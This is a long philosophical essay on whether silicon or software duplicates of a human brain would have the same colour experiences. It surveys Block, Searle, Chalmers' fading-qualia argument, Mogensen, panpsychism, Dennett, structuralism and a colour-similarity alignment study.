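On Seth's theory, an ordinary digital duplicate of Ruth would see nothing. He doesn't insist on carbon, so a duplicate made of some other living material might be conscious, but we can't tell from the theory what colours it would see.

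### Block and the physiology of colour

Block's view depends less on life. In January 2026 he discussed his article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Carroll summarises Block as holding that experience depends on how a brain carries out its computations as well as on what it computes. A creature with different chemistry could still be conscious if its chemical reactions did the same sort of physiological work.

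In the interview, Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, decisions and speech. He thinks we may build machines that have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Ruth's duplicate certainly has access to the fact that the apple is red, because that information guides what it says and does. Block's view leaves open whether the duplicate experiences any colour when it looks at the apple.

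If physiology matters, it might affect which colours a creature sees as well as whether it sees any. Block describes a possible human example. The eye has two kinds of cone that are mainly responsible for telling red from green, each with its own pigment. In one inherited form of colour blindness, both kinds contain the first pigment, and in another, both contain the second. A person who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments swapped. Martine Nida-Rümelin was the first to point out that such people, whose vision is called pseudonormal, might have red and green experiences reversed. Block says calculations show they exist, but nobody has identified one, since they would behave much like everyone else.

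The inversion follows only if the colour a person sees depends on which nerve pathway is active. In a pseudonormal person, tomatoes excite the pathway that grass excites in others, so on this view tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to most people. But if the colour depends on what the pathway has come to do in her brain, tomatoes may look red to her. Block says that we can't test the assumptions needed to choose between these two views.

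An inversion of this kind shows how physiology could affect colour experience, but even a confirmed case would not refute Chalmers. His principle of organizational invariance rules out different experiences only in systems with the same functional organization. A pseudonormal brain receives its inputs along different routes, so its organization differs from a normal brain's unless the two pathways have exactly matching connections to everything else.

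Chalmers objects to all views of this kind. The molecules in a neuron change constantly while its function stays the same. If a switch from neurons to silicon can alter Ruth's colours, he sees no principled reason why these smaller changes should not. Biological theorists can answer that there is a principled line to draw. Water is still water when some of its molecules are replaced by others of the same kind, and neural activity can likewise remain neural activity. This answer works well if biology determines only whether there is experience. But if fine details of physiology determine which colour a person sees, the theorist has to say which details matter and why they stay constant enough for Ruth's apples to look the same from one day to the next.

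### Searle's patient

John Searle, who introduced the name "biological naturalism", described his own version of the neuron-replacement thought experiment in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Surgeons gradually put silicon into a patient's brain, and her conscious experience shrinks. Her doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say "I see a red object in front of me". If the operation continues, she loses all conscious experience, and observers cannot tell.

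This would be a good answer to the fading qualia argument if it worked. Searle's patient knows that she is losing her sight but can no longer say so, whereas Joe, the spectator in Chalmers' argument whose brain is half replaced, is wrong about what he experiences.

Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could correspond to this knowledge. She is supposed to have a new belief, that she is blind, and to feel amazed and want to cry out. Unless her mind is independent of her brain, something in the brain must correspond to these new states. It can't be the remaining neurons, because they are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, when they would have supported her ordinary beliefs. Nor would Searle say that the chips are having the new thoughts. That leaves only some interaction between neurons and chips that produces amazement without affecting the processing anywhere,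 which Chalmers considers magical.

Biological theorists should accept the reply too, because they think conscious thoughts are patterns of neural activity, and the surviving patterns have not changed. They might object that the patterns mean something different once the surrounding tissue has gone. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if activity that used to support the thought "there's a red object" now supported an accurate thought about going blind.

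Searle also considered the possibility that the patient might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers answers that her organization would then have changed, so his principle would not apply to her.

Chalmers grants that a change from neurons to silicon might just conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it much harder to believe that the change could turn enjoyment of a basketball game into the thought of being trapped in a horror film. His reply therefore rules out a patient who knows that her colours are disappearing, but not one who, like Joe, keeps the same thoughts while her colours change or disappear. Some biological theorists are willing to accept such a case, and Mogensen names Block as one.

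### Mogensen's borderline brain

Mogensen tries to show that a biological theorist can avoid Joe. Suppose that the spectator's whole experience of the basketball game, including the bright uniforms and the shouting crowd, is a single pattern of activity across his brain. The surgeons preserve this pattern and change only what it is made of. On this theory, a different experience would require a different pattern of brain activity, and the spectator never acquires one. Instead, it gradually becomes less clear that the pattern still counts as brain activity.

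Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, because the facts don't settle the question, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else. Similarly, midway through the operation it is indeterminate whether Joe has the spectator's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. He doesn't see tepid pink, because no pattern of brain activity for seeing tepid pink ever arises.

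One theory of vague words makes this more precise by treating a vague word as having many acceptable definitions. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose, using invented figures, that acceptable definitions of "brain" can set the minimum share of neurons anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The operation then goes as follows.

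| Neurons remaining | Definitions on which it is a brain | Vivid red experience? | Faded or different colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | all | yes | no |
| 60 per cent | three-quarters | indeterminate | no |
| 50 per cent | half | indeterminate | no |
| 40 per cent | a quarter | indeterminate | no |
| 10 per cent | none | no | no |

On every acceptable definition, the person at 50 per cent is either right to say that he sees bright red or isn't conscious at all, so he is never conscious but wrong about his colours. We also can't truly say of any particular neuron that he saw vivid red before losing that neuron and nothing afterwards, because different definitions put the boundary in different places.

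Joe will still claim to be definitely conscious, and he will be mistaken. Mogensen doesn't think this mistake helps Chalmers, whose premise is that conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately. Our evidence for that premise comes from people who are definitely conscious, and we have no uncontroversial borderline cases from which to learn what a borderline person would know about himself.

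The more common objection is that consciousness can't have borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, have the intuition that there is either something it is like to be a creature or nothing. Trying to imagine a borderline case doesn't help, because people tend to imagine a faint experience, which is still definitely an experience. Mogensen replies that there are few explicit arguments for a sharp boundary. Evolution led from single cells to human beings by small steps, and it would be surprising if one of those steps had introduced experience all at once. He adds that "brain activity" is obviously a vague term, so anyone who thinks that experience is brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases. Insisting that there are none comes close to assuming that the biological theory is false.

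### Why the experience has to go as a whole

The case is harder for Mogensen if the surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that encode visual information. We might then expect the spectator to lose his visual experience but keep his headache. He would be conscious but see nothing, and he would still sincerely describe the red uniforms. Chalmers' argument would apply to him as it did to Joe.

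Mogensen avoids this by assuming what he calls neural holism, on which activity in one part of the network gives rise to experience only because it belongs to an overall pattern that combines information from across the brain. The neurons responsible for the headache therefore can't produce one on their own. The spectator has his entire original experience, colours included, if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if the pattern doesn't. In borderline cases, it is indeterminate whether he has any.

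The assumption is compatible with the fact that people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex still have experiences. Their overall pattern still exists, but it no longer contains visual information. In the spectator's brain, the chips still supply that information to the whole.

Holism has some support. At any moment, a person's experiences seem to belong together in one overall experience, and holism explains this by treating the whole as basic. Chalmers has defended a form of holism, with caveats, so he can't easily dismiss Mogensen's assumption. Victor Lamme's theory counts against holism, because it says local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. But the theory also says this activity need not be available for report, which casts doubt on Chalmers' premise that people can judge their experiences accurately. Mogensen concludes that his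 opponents face a dilemma, though he allows there may be a way out.

Mogensen's position also has a consequence for colour that he doesn't discuss. Suppose surgeons replace only a small colour-processing area in Ruth's brain with a silicon circuit. What remains is clearly still a brain, so on his account she keeps her original experience and the apple looks the same red as before. Her colours also won't change if the surgeons switch back and forth between the neural circuit and the silicon one. Mogensen's biological theorist therefore agrees with Chalmers about this operation.

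Chalmers thinks the complete duplicate sees red and the biological theorist thinks it sees nothing, but neither thinks that any system between the brain and the duplicate sees blue. Mogensen's reply therefore defends the view that the duplicate has no experience. It doesn't help someone who thinks the duplicate sees different colours, because according to the reply, no different experience appears at any stage.

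### Ever fainter handwriting

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries, which we can't discover. If they are right, there is an exact number of neurons below which Ruth's head no longer contains a brain. If experience is brain activity, a vivid experience could then vanish with the loss of a single neuron. Even the theory used in the table above has the uncomfortable implication that the series has a last conscious system, although we can't truly say of any particular system that it is the last.

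Mogensen argues that a sudden end of this kind isn't absurd. He imagines repeatedly writing a sentence about someone wearing bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright in the last readable sentence as in the first. After that, there is no sentence left to describe any socks.

He suggests that experience could end in the same way. Ruth's experience represents an apple as bright red. As the surgeons replace her neurons, the experience may degrade as the handwriting does while still representing the apple as bright red, until it no longer represents the apple at all, without the apple ever having looked pink to her.

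This would also explain why a half-replaced subject notices nothing. As G. E. Moore observed in 1903, when people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If Ruth knows her experience mainly through what it represents, and what it represents hasn't changed, it isn't strange that she doesn't notice that the experience itself has degraded.

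Mogensen's comparison shows that a gradual decline can have an abrupt effect, but it is less clear that the comparison fits the operation. Faint writing has less pencil on the page, whereas a half-silicon brain has as much activity as before, with signals just as strong. The only thing that has declined is how clearly the whole counts as a brain. The comparison works only if that decline makes the whole less able to carry an experience, and someone who doesn't already hold a biological theory has little reason to think it does.

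Nick Bostrom made a related suggestion in 2006, that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original's but there is less of it, much as there is less pain when fewer people are suffering. Mogensen points out that this doesn't explain how the series ends. If the quality stays the same through the final step, the silicon system is conscious. If it stays the same only until the final step, experience disappears suddenly after all.

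### Sudden disappearance through a bifurcation

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden disappearance with a mathematical model, which Mogensen describes and criticizes. H measures how vivid an experience is, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Since L can be negative in this model, it can't be a simple count and must be on some adjusted scale. The rate at which vividness changes is

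dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness settles where this rate is zero. Apart from H = 0, the stable solution is H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2, which exists only when L is at least −0.25. An experience that starts out vivid therefore settles at these levels as the number of neurons falls.

| L | Settled vividness, H |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| anything lower | 0 |

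Mathematicians call this kind of abrupt change in a system's stable states a bifurcation. When L drops from −0.25 to slightly below it, the vividness settles at 0 instead of 0.71, and no value of L makes it settle at 0.3.

This result is awkward for Chalmers, who rejected sudden disappearance partly because he claimed that one quantity always depends continuously on another in the basic laws. Here the law is smooth, yet the level at which experience settles changes abruptly.

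Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this one, and say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. Mogensen also points out that in their model H passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, and the equation doesn't determine whether that takes a moment or a year. Only the stability of a level changes discontinuously, and Mogensen doubts that stability is a quantity in the sense that Chalmers' claim requires. Sebastián and Martínez can't reply that a person is conscious only while H is at a stable level, because any vividness above zero already means that there is an experience.

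His point about time is especially important because, while vividness is collapsing, the subject has a faded experience but still reports a vivid one, and so briefly makes Joe's mistake. That mistake is easier to accept if it lasts a tenth of a second than if it lasts all afternoon. The table shows that the model also includes some ordinary fading before the collapse, but we can't say whether Ruth should notice it without knowing what the units mean. H measures only vividness, so in the model Ruth's red weakens somewhat and then disappears, without turning blue.

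### The inner nature of matter

For the duplicate to see different colours from the original, silicon must support experience but change what it is like. Panpsychism offers one way this could happen. Physics describes what particles do and how they are related, but leaves open what they are like in themselves. Panpsychists think the inner nature of particles is mental. In a more cautious version, panprotopsychism, particles need not be conscious, but their inner nature gives rise to consciousness when they are suitably arranged.

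Panpsychism appeals partly because it answers a well-known argument against materialism. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without experience. If such a world is possible, the argument goes, then experience is something beyond the physical. Panpsychists reply that the particles in this conceivable world do what ours do but have a different inner nature, so it isn't a complete copy of our world.

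Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that nobody who accepts this reply has good reason to accept organizational invariance. He has the cautious version of panpsychism in mind, and notes that Chalmers is sympathetic to both views. Suppose surgeons replace a subject's neurons with other parts that do the same job. There are three possible results.

- The subject has no experience, so organizational invariance is false.
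- She has a different experience, so organizational invariance is false.
- She has exactly the same experience. The new parts might be transistors, vacuum tubes or even people, with very different numbers and arrangements of particles, so the inner nature of the particles seems to have no role in determining what she experiences.

A panpsychist could respond that inner nature determines only whether there is experience, while something else determines which kind. Sebastián answers that panpsychism, which was meant to avoid the argument against materialism, would then face another form of it, because there could be a complete copy of our world, inner natures included, in which people saw different colours.

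The third result may be less damaging than Sebastián thinks. Chips and neurons contain the same basic kinds of particle. Perhaps an experience depends on both the inner nature of those particles and the functional organization they support. Ruth and her duplicate would then have the same experience because they share both, although a difference in inner nature would have changed the colours they see. A panpsychist who held this view would still have to explain why the detailed arrangement of the particles doesn't matter, but the view isn't obviously inconsistent.

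In the second result, Ruth's duplicate sees different colours. Sebastián considers a mild version, in which replacing the relevant neurons changes a particular red, RED34, into another experience, RED*34. The new experience is related to all other colours just as the old one was, so the subject couldn't detect the change by comparing their own experiences. He calls two such experiences supersimilar, but doubts that the idea makes sense. He finds it unclear what makes two experiences different if the subject can't tell them apart and they lead to the same behaviour.

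Sebastián also has an argument based on switching. In it, Marta lives in a world that no physical test could distinguish from ours, but it contains two kinds of matter with different inner natures. Only one kind gives rise to experience. Marta's brain is made entirely of that kind, and she has a terrible headache. Surgeons install a copy of her pain circuit made of the other kind, with a switch between the two circuits. When they switch to the copy, her pain stops, but she still believes that her head hurts. If the second kind of matter gave rise to a different colour experience instead of none, the same operation on a colour circuit would change Marta's experience of red to one of blue without her noticing.

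Marta's two circuits are alike in every respect that physics describes, and if panpsychism is true, we couldn't determine by observation whether our world is like hers. People in her world have all the evidence we have against fading and dancing qualia, and they are wrong. So Sebastián concludes that a panpsychist can't use that evidence to support organizational invariance. Chalmers remarked in discussion that dancing qualia involve only momentary errors, which the massive switching in the brain might explain. Sebastián replies that the surgeons can leave the second circuit connected, so that Marta's error continues for as long as they like.

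Panpsychists might answer that a world with one inner nature for each kind of particle is simpler than Marta's, and that scientists ordinarily prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Sebastián thinks they can't dismiss her world that easily, just as someone debating the laws of nature can't ignore the possibility that the sun won't rise tomorrow. His standard seems too demanding, because we can take that possibility seriously in a debate and still have good reason to expect a sunrise.

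Sebastián concludes that we should give up either panpsychism or organizational invariance, but he doesn't say which. Someone who finds dancing qualia unbelievable can treat his argument as a reason to reject panpsychism. Panpsychists who keep their view have a reason to think that Ruth's duplicate might see a different colour, but they would need to know how inner natures combine into colours before predicting that it sees blue.

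## The same colours by another route: colour as function or structure

Silicon might change Ruth's experience if that experience has an inner nature beyond anything her brain does, but many philosophers deny that it has one. They agree with Chalmers that Ruth's duplicate sees the apple as she does, but they don't rely on his thought experiments about surgeons and switches. They think that once the duplicate tells colours apart, remembers them, reacts to them and judges them as Ruth does, nothing is left that could make its colours different from hers. Other philosophers start from the ways colours resemble one another and ask whether those resemblances settle what each colour looks like.

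### Locke's argument applied twice

Locke thought that an apple's redness is a power of its surface to produce a certain experience in people who look at it. Dennett (1991), in *Lovely and Suspect Qualities*, applies Locke's argument to the experience itself. When Ruth looks at the apple, the light puts her brain into a different state from the one a lime would cause. Because of its physical properties, such as which neurons are firing and how they connect to others, this state tends to make her say "red", brake at a traffic light, and judge that she is seeing something red. If red things upset her, it also tends to make her uneasy. Dennett holds that the redness of her experience is simply the tendency to have these effects, and that a further quality in her mind would not help to explain anything she does or thinks.

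The digital duplicate has no neurons, but one of its states has the same tendencies as the state the original person is in when she sees red. On Dennett's account, seeing red is nothing more than being in a state with those tendencies, so the duplicate sees red too.

This is strict, or reductive, functionalism applied to colour. Dennett is also the best-known illusionist about consciousness, which means he holds that experiences seem to have private, indescribable qualities but don't have them. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he grants that conscious experience is real and has properties, and denies only that these properties are special in the ways philosophers have claimed for qualia. On his view, Ruth and her duplicate would both see red, and if they thought their experiences also had a private, indescribable quality, they would be making the same mistake.

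*Function and Phenomenology* (1995) recommends identifying experience with a set of functions that carry information and control behaviour, because this is simple. We then don't need to add experience to the basic ingredients of nature or explain why it varies with what the brain does. Chalmers asks why certain brain processes give rise to experience, and the paper objects that this wording already treats them as two things. It offers the identity as the hypothesis to try first, and says that it isn't obviously true. Simplicity favours the identity only if the identity leaves nothing unexplained, and Chalmers thinks it leaves out how red looks.

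### What introspection can reach

Reductive functionalists have a better reason, which concerns the evidence for an extra quality. If Ruth is sure that her red has a quality beyond everything it leads her to do, say and think, processes in her brain produce that conviction, and matching processes run in her duplicate. The duplicate would be just as sure, and would say so in the same words, even if its experience had a different quality or none. Her introspection (her judgement about her own experience) responds only to what she and the duplicate share, so her conviction can't be evidence that there is something they might not share.

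A defender of qualia will answer that Ruth is directly aware of the quality and doesn't infer it from her conviction. Dennett tests this answer on two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who loved their company's coffee when they joined and now dislike it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him but his standards have changed. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him. Dennett argues that neither can tell by introspection whether he is right. A taster's judgement depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste, and it doesn't show how much each has changed.

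Blind tastings or a study of the tasters' nerves might settle an extreme case. In Dennett's harder case, a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty. Chase slowly adapts until he passes every test as he did before. Suppose physiologists find that the adaptation happened where his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. This comparison may come before the taste quality arises, so that sugar now tastes as it used to, or afterwards, so that sugar still tastes salty and his memories have changed to match. Dennett says that neither the physiology nor Chase's own opinion can decide between these accounts.

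Dennett also considers comparing two people's colour experiences directly, using a cable that feeds one person's visual experience into the other's brain. The receiver reports a yellow sky and red grass. When the technician turns the plug over, the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass. The technician could find the right way up only by seeing which way made the two people's reports agree, but the cable was meant to provide better evidence than reports. Ruth and her duplicate already give the same reports, so a cable adjusted to make them agree would tell us nothing new.

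These cases are better evidence about what people can know than about what exists. Chase may be unable to tell whether his coffee has changed in six years, and still be right that it tastes of something now. To reach his conclusion, Dennett also needs the premise that we shouldn't believe in a quality that explains nothing and that nobody can detect. That is a sensible rule for things scientists propose to explain their data, but Chalmers considers the look of red to be part of the data.

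### What the functionalist has to deny

Unlike Chalmers, a reductive functionalist has to say that no laws of nature could allow a blue-seeing duplicate. Dennett goes further and denies that there is any difference to conceive of, although most people who hear Locke's story of the violets and marigolds think they understand it.

Shoemaker argued that anyone who accepts a case like Wittgenstein's, in which a man's colours change overnight, should accept a hidden inversion too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this kind of argument into four steps.

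1. A woman wakes up to find that her colours have been swapped, and she says so.
2. She learns to call tomatoes "red" again, but remembers that they used to look different.
3. She loses these memories, and now behaves as if she had only had amnesia.
4. If this is possible, someone could have had swapped colours from birth without anyone being able to tell.

Dennett doubts the middle steps. If the woman now names colours as easily as before, perhaps they look the way they used to and she misremembers how they looked.

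Other functionalists can accept all four steps, which lead only to two people who behave alike. The swap may have left a difference in the woman's nerve pathways or in the links between her vision and her memory. Her functional organization would then differ from other people's, and a functionalist can allow that her colours differ too. But a functionalist has to hold that no swap could leave the whole internal organization unchanged.

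Many people will feel they can conceive of this as well. A functionalist can compare them to someone who thinks he can conceive of gold with a different atomic number. That person is probably imagining another metal that looks like gold, but it is harder to say what someone who imagines a blue-seeing duplicate is imagining. Perhaps it is a system in which red apples cause the state that has the functional role of Ruth's blue experience. That system wouldn't be a duplicate, but people who find the case conceivable will usually insist that they meant something else.

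Functionalists also disagree about whether a state's function includes its links to things outside the body. Block's Inverted Earth example is an argument against including them. Every object on Inverted Earth has the complementary colour to its counterpart here, and a visitor arrives wearing lenses that reverse the colours again, so nothing looks different to her. Block argues that after fifty years her colour words and thoughts will fit the local colours, and her experience of red grass will have the external links of a red experience, even though the grass still looks green to her. This argument doesn't affect functionalists who consider only what happens inside the body, and their version of functionalism is the one that matches Chalmers' principle of organizational invariance.

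### Four hues and two tables

The structural argument starts from how similar colours look to each other. A hypothetical subject sees only four hues and rates how different each pair looks, with 0 meaning no difference. The figures in both tables are invented.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Green | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

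Nobody could tell from the subject's table of ratings if red things looked green to her and green things looked red. She would give exactly the same ratings either way, because red and green each differ by 4 from yellow and by 4 from blue.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Green | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

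Here the same swap would change the subject's ratings. She would rate red things as differing from yellow things by 3 instead of 4, because to her they would look as different as green and yellow. Any other reshuffling would also change the ratings. All six pairs have different ratings, so a reshuffling that preserved the table would have to leave each pair with the same two hues. Red is the only hue in both the pair rated 4 and the pair rated 6, so it has to stay where it is, and similar reasoning applies to the other three.

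A single irregularity wouldn't rule out every exchange of colours. Suppose we changed only two ratings in the first table, making blue and red differ by 5, and yellow and green by 3. The subject could still exchange red with blue and yellow with green together without altering any rating.

### Palmer's constraint

Human colours seem more like the second table, though philosophers still argue about it. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three inversions that avoid the problem of vivid yellows being lighter than vivid blues. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. But other irregularities might still make these inversions detectable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Pale bluish-red is pink, which looks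 quite unlike the vivid version, but pale greenish-yellow looks much like vivid greenish-yellow.

Palmer also described a more general limit, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can show how a person's colour experiences relate to one another, but not anything about them that could vary while those relations stayed the same. Palmer thought that biological interventions on a single subject offered the best hope of learning more, but that objective knowledge of another person's experience seemed impossible.

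His constraint would apply even if colour space had no symmetry. Asymmetry would make any rearrangement of one set of colours detectable, but two people might still have entirely different sets of colours, with the same relations within each set.

### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether similarity alone is enough to pick out individual colours. Using 93 colours, they collected online ratings of how different the two colours in a pair looked. They had 426 participants with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, probably red-green in most cases. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs (including each colour with itself), so the researchers combined ratings from groups of 128 people to build a map of colours for each group, with colours further apart the more different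 they looked.

They then compared the maps of two groups without telling the computer which point in either map was which colour. The method looks for the matching that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first map, D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching i with k. The sum grows when the method matches two colours that are far apart in one map with two that are close together in the other. With two copies of the first four-hue table, the correct matching and the red-green swap would both give a sum of zero, so the method couldn't distinguish them. With two copies of the second table, only the correct matching would give zero.

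The researchers used the labels only after this, to check how often the method had matched a colour with itself. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups, and the averages were as follows.

| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
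| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The last comparison almost failed even though the two kinds of group often agreed about distances, with a correlation of 0.66 in one example. Kawakita and colleagues think the matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind map. A correlation can therefore hide a local difference that prevents the maps from matching.

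The success within each group suggests that human colour similarities are irregular enough to give most colours a roughly unique place. But a person with unusual colours would barely affect a map based on 128 people, and the researchers estimate that mapping one person's colours would take more than 4,000 ratings. The ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look to them.

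The experiment can't settle what Ruth's duplicate sees, but it helps to show which rearrangements of human colours are compatible with ratings like Ruth's.

### From a colour's place to its quality

Suppose human colour space, like the second table, permits no swap. If the duplicate sees blue where Ruth sees red, and sees only human colours, then its colours can't have all the same similarities as hers. It would misjudge how alike its colours looked, and so be wrong about its own experience, as Joe was. This is a problem for Chalmers' claim that a series of systems could pass from red through purple to blue without changing the structure of experience, because the structure would have to change if all the colours along the way were human ones.

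But the duplicate might see colours that no human has seen. We could replace the four hues in the second table with four unfamiliar ones that differ from one another by the same amounts, and every number would stay the same, just as four villages on another island could be exactly as far apart as four villages here. Sebastián's two supersimilar reds are an example. To show that the duplicate sees red, a structural argument needs the further premise that a colour's quality is nothing more than its relations to other experiences.

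Several writers accept this premise or something close to it. Lyre, who defends neurophenomenal structuralism, describes particular experiences as "strictly relational affairs". Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues against Palmer that nobody can coherently specify two sets of experiences that differ in quality but share all their relations, so such a case is logically impossible. Fleming and Shea (2024) consider a weaker thesis, that the relations make up part of what an experience is like, which would leave room for unfamiliar colours.

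Other writers deny that experiences with the same structure must have the same quality. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, argues that two people could share the whole structure of colour experience and still see every colour differently. Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structure as necessary for having the same experiences, but don't claim that it is sufficient.

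Harrison's argument is somewhat persuasive, since it is hard to say anything about the unfamiliar hues except that they are unfamiliar. But nobody can fully describe red to a person blind from birth either, and most of us don't conclude that there is nothing to describe. It also seems natural to say that red looks more like orange than like green because of how the three colours look, which suggests that the similarities between colours depend on their qualities.

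The first table raises another difficulty for structuralists, because red and green have exactly the same pattern of relations in it. If a quality were only such a pattern, the two hues would have the same quality, yet the subject sees a large difference between them. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply to Palmer, suggests that a colour experience also depends on relations to things outside colour space. For example, red may seem warm and blue cool. Such links could distinguish hues whose relations to other colours match, but they can't rule out unfamiliar hues with the same links unless the structuralist's premise is already true.

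Similarity ratings also don't show that a system has any experience. Kawakita and colleagues report that large language models can produce colour similarities that the same method matches with those of people with typical vision. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, only 1.08 per cent of colours matched correctly between the language model GPT-4's map and the colour-blind participants' map, so GPT-4's ratings fit typical vision specifically. Allen agrees with Kawakita and colleagues that this doesn't show that the models see colours. It also doesn't count against Chalmers' principle, because a language model that reproduces human ratings isn't a functional isomorph of a human brain.

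A structuralist therefore has to say which relations matter and what has to stand in them. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) applies integrated information theory, looking for structures of cause and effect in a physical substrate that mirror the structure of experience. On such a theory, a duplicate could share Ruth's colour judgements without sharing the structure that matters. If the relevant relations are those among experiences, the structuralist argument applies only if the duplicate has experiences. The fading qualia argument is meant to show that it does. Someone who accepts both that argument and the view that a colour is only its relations to other experiences can conclude, without relying on the switch or the noticing principle, that the duplicate sees red.

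## Whether a computer program can be a functional duplicate

In Chalmers' thought experiments, Ruth's duplicate is a network of chips, one for each neuron, all working at once and wired together as her neurons are. A program on an ordinary computer instead represents her neurons as numbers in memory, which a few processors update in turn. To extend Chalmers' conclusion to such a program, we also have to show that stored numbers can count as parts that affect one another, and that it doesn't matter if they do so only through a shared processor.

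### One neuron in a program

Suppose the program simulates a neuron, N, in Ruth's visual cortex. Signals from neurons A and B push N towards firing, and signals from neuron C hold it back. The computer's memory stores N's present charge and, for each neuron, a 1 if it has just fired or a 0 if it hasn't. In each round, the program reduces N's charge by a tenth, adds a fixed amount for each of A and B that has just fired, and subtracts a fixed amount if C has. N fires if the total reaches 1. These figures are invented, and a realistic model would include far more about each cell.

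| Step | What the processor does | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads N's charge, 0.60, and multiplies it by 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Reads A's entry, which is 1, and adds 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 3 | Reads B's entry, which is 0, and adds nothing | 1.04 |
| 4 | Reads C's entry, which is 1, and subtracts 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 5 | Compares the total with 1 and records that N hasn't fired | 0.84 |

The processor stores this result, does the same for every other neuron, and only then replaces the old numbers with the new ones. Each simulated neuron therefore responds to the state of the others in the previous round, as the components of the toy network did. Each round corresponds to one small step of time in Ruth's brain.

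If B's entry had been 1, B would have added 0.30 and the total would have been 1.14. The processor would then have recorded that N fired, and every neuron that receives signals from N would have had a different total in the next round.

Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the formal structure of the computation. The computer in the example seems to meet this condition. B's entry is a physical state, such as an electric charge in a memory chip, and it affects the charges that the processor stores in N's part of the memory. Combinations of entries that never occur while Ruth looks at the apple would also affect those charges if they did occur. A film of her neurons firing wouldn't meet the condition, because changing one frame doesn't affect the next.

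A's entry acts on N's only through the processor. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Chalmers says that a simulation could still contain 84 billion interacting neurons, and that he doesn't see why a common processor should prevent it from being conscious. Neurons also mostly act on one another indirectly, through chemicals that cross the gaps between them.

His earlier case of the clerk also supports this, since the processor is like the clerk and the memory is like the written records. Engineers could get from chips to a program in similar steps. They might first merge two neighbouring chips into one faster chip that does both jobs in turn and sends each signal at the right moment, then add a third chip's job, and so on. At each stage they could put the old and new versions of a circuit in Ruth's head with a switch between them, and the rest of her brain would receive the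 same signals either way. If her inability to notice a switch is a good reason to think chips give her the same colours as neurons, it seems an equally good reason to think a program does.

### Harnad's furnace

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) replies that a program can simulate a mind without producing one. He accepts that computers can model almost any physical process, and that a good model explains how the process works. But a simulated furnace doesn't heat a real house, and nothing in a simulated solar system orbits or attracts anything. A plastic artificial heart can pump blood, but a computer running a perfect model of a heart can't.

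Harnad thinks people treat a simulated mind differently from other simulations because they can't observe feeling from the outside. Anyone can see that a simulated furnace doesn't heat the house, but only the system itself could tell whether it feels anything, so a simulated brain seems to lack nothing. Feeling may still, like heat, depend on which physical processes take place and not just on the computation they carry out.

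Harnad objects to the claim that computation alone can produce feeling. He allows that a synthetic system without neurons might feel, so his view is not one of the biological theories of experience. On his view, a network of chips could therefore have a better chance of feeling than a program, if the chips reproduced whatever physical process matters.

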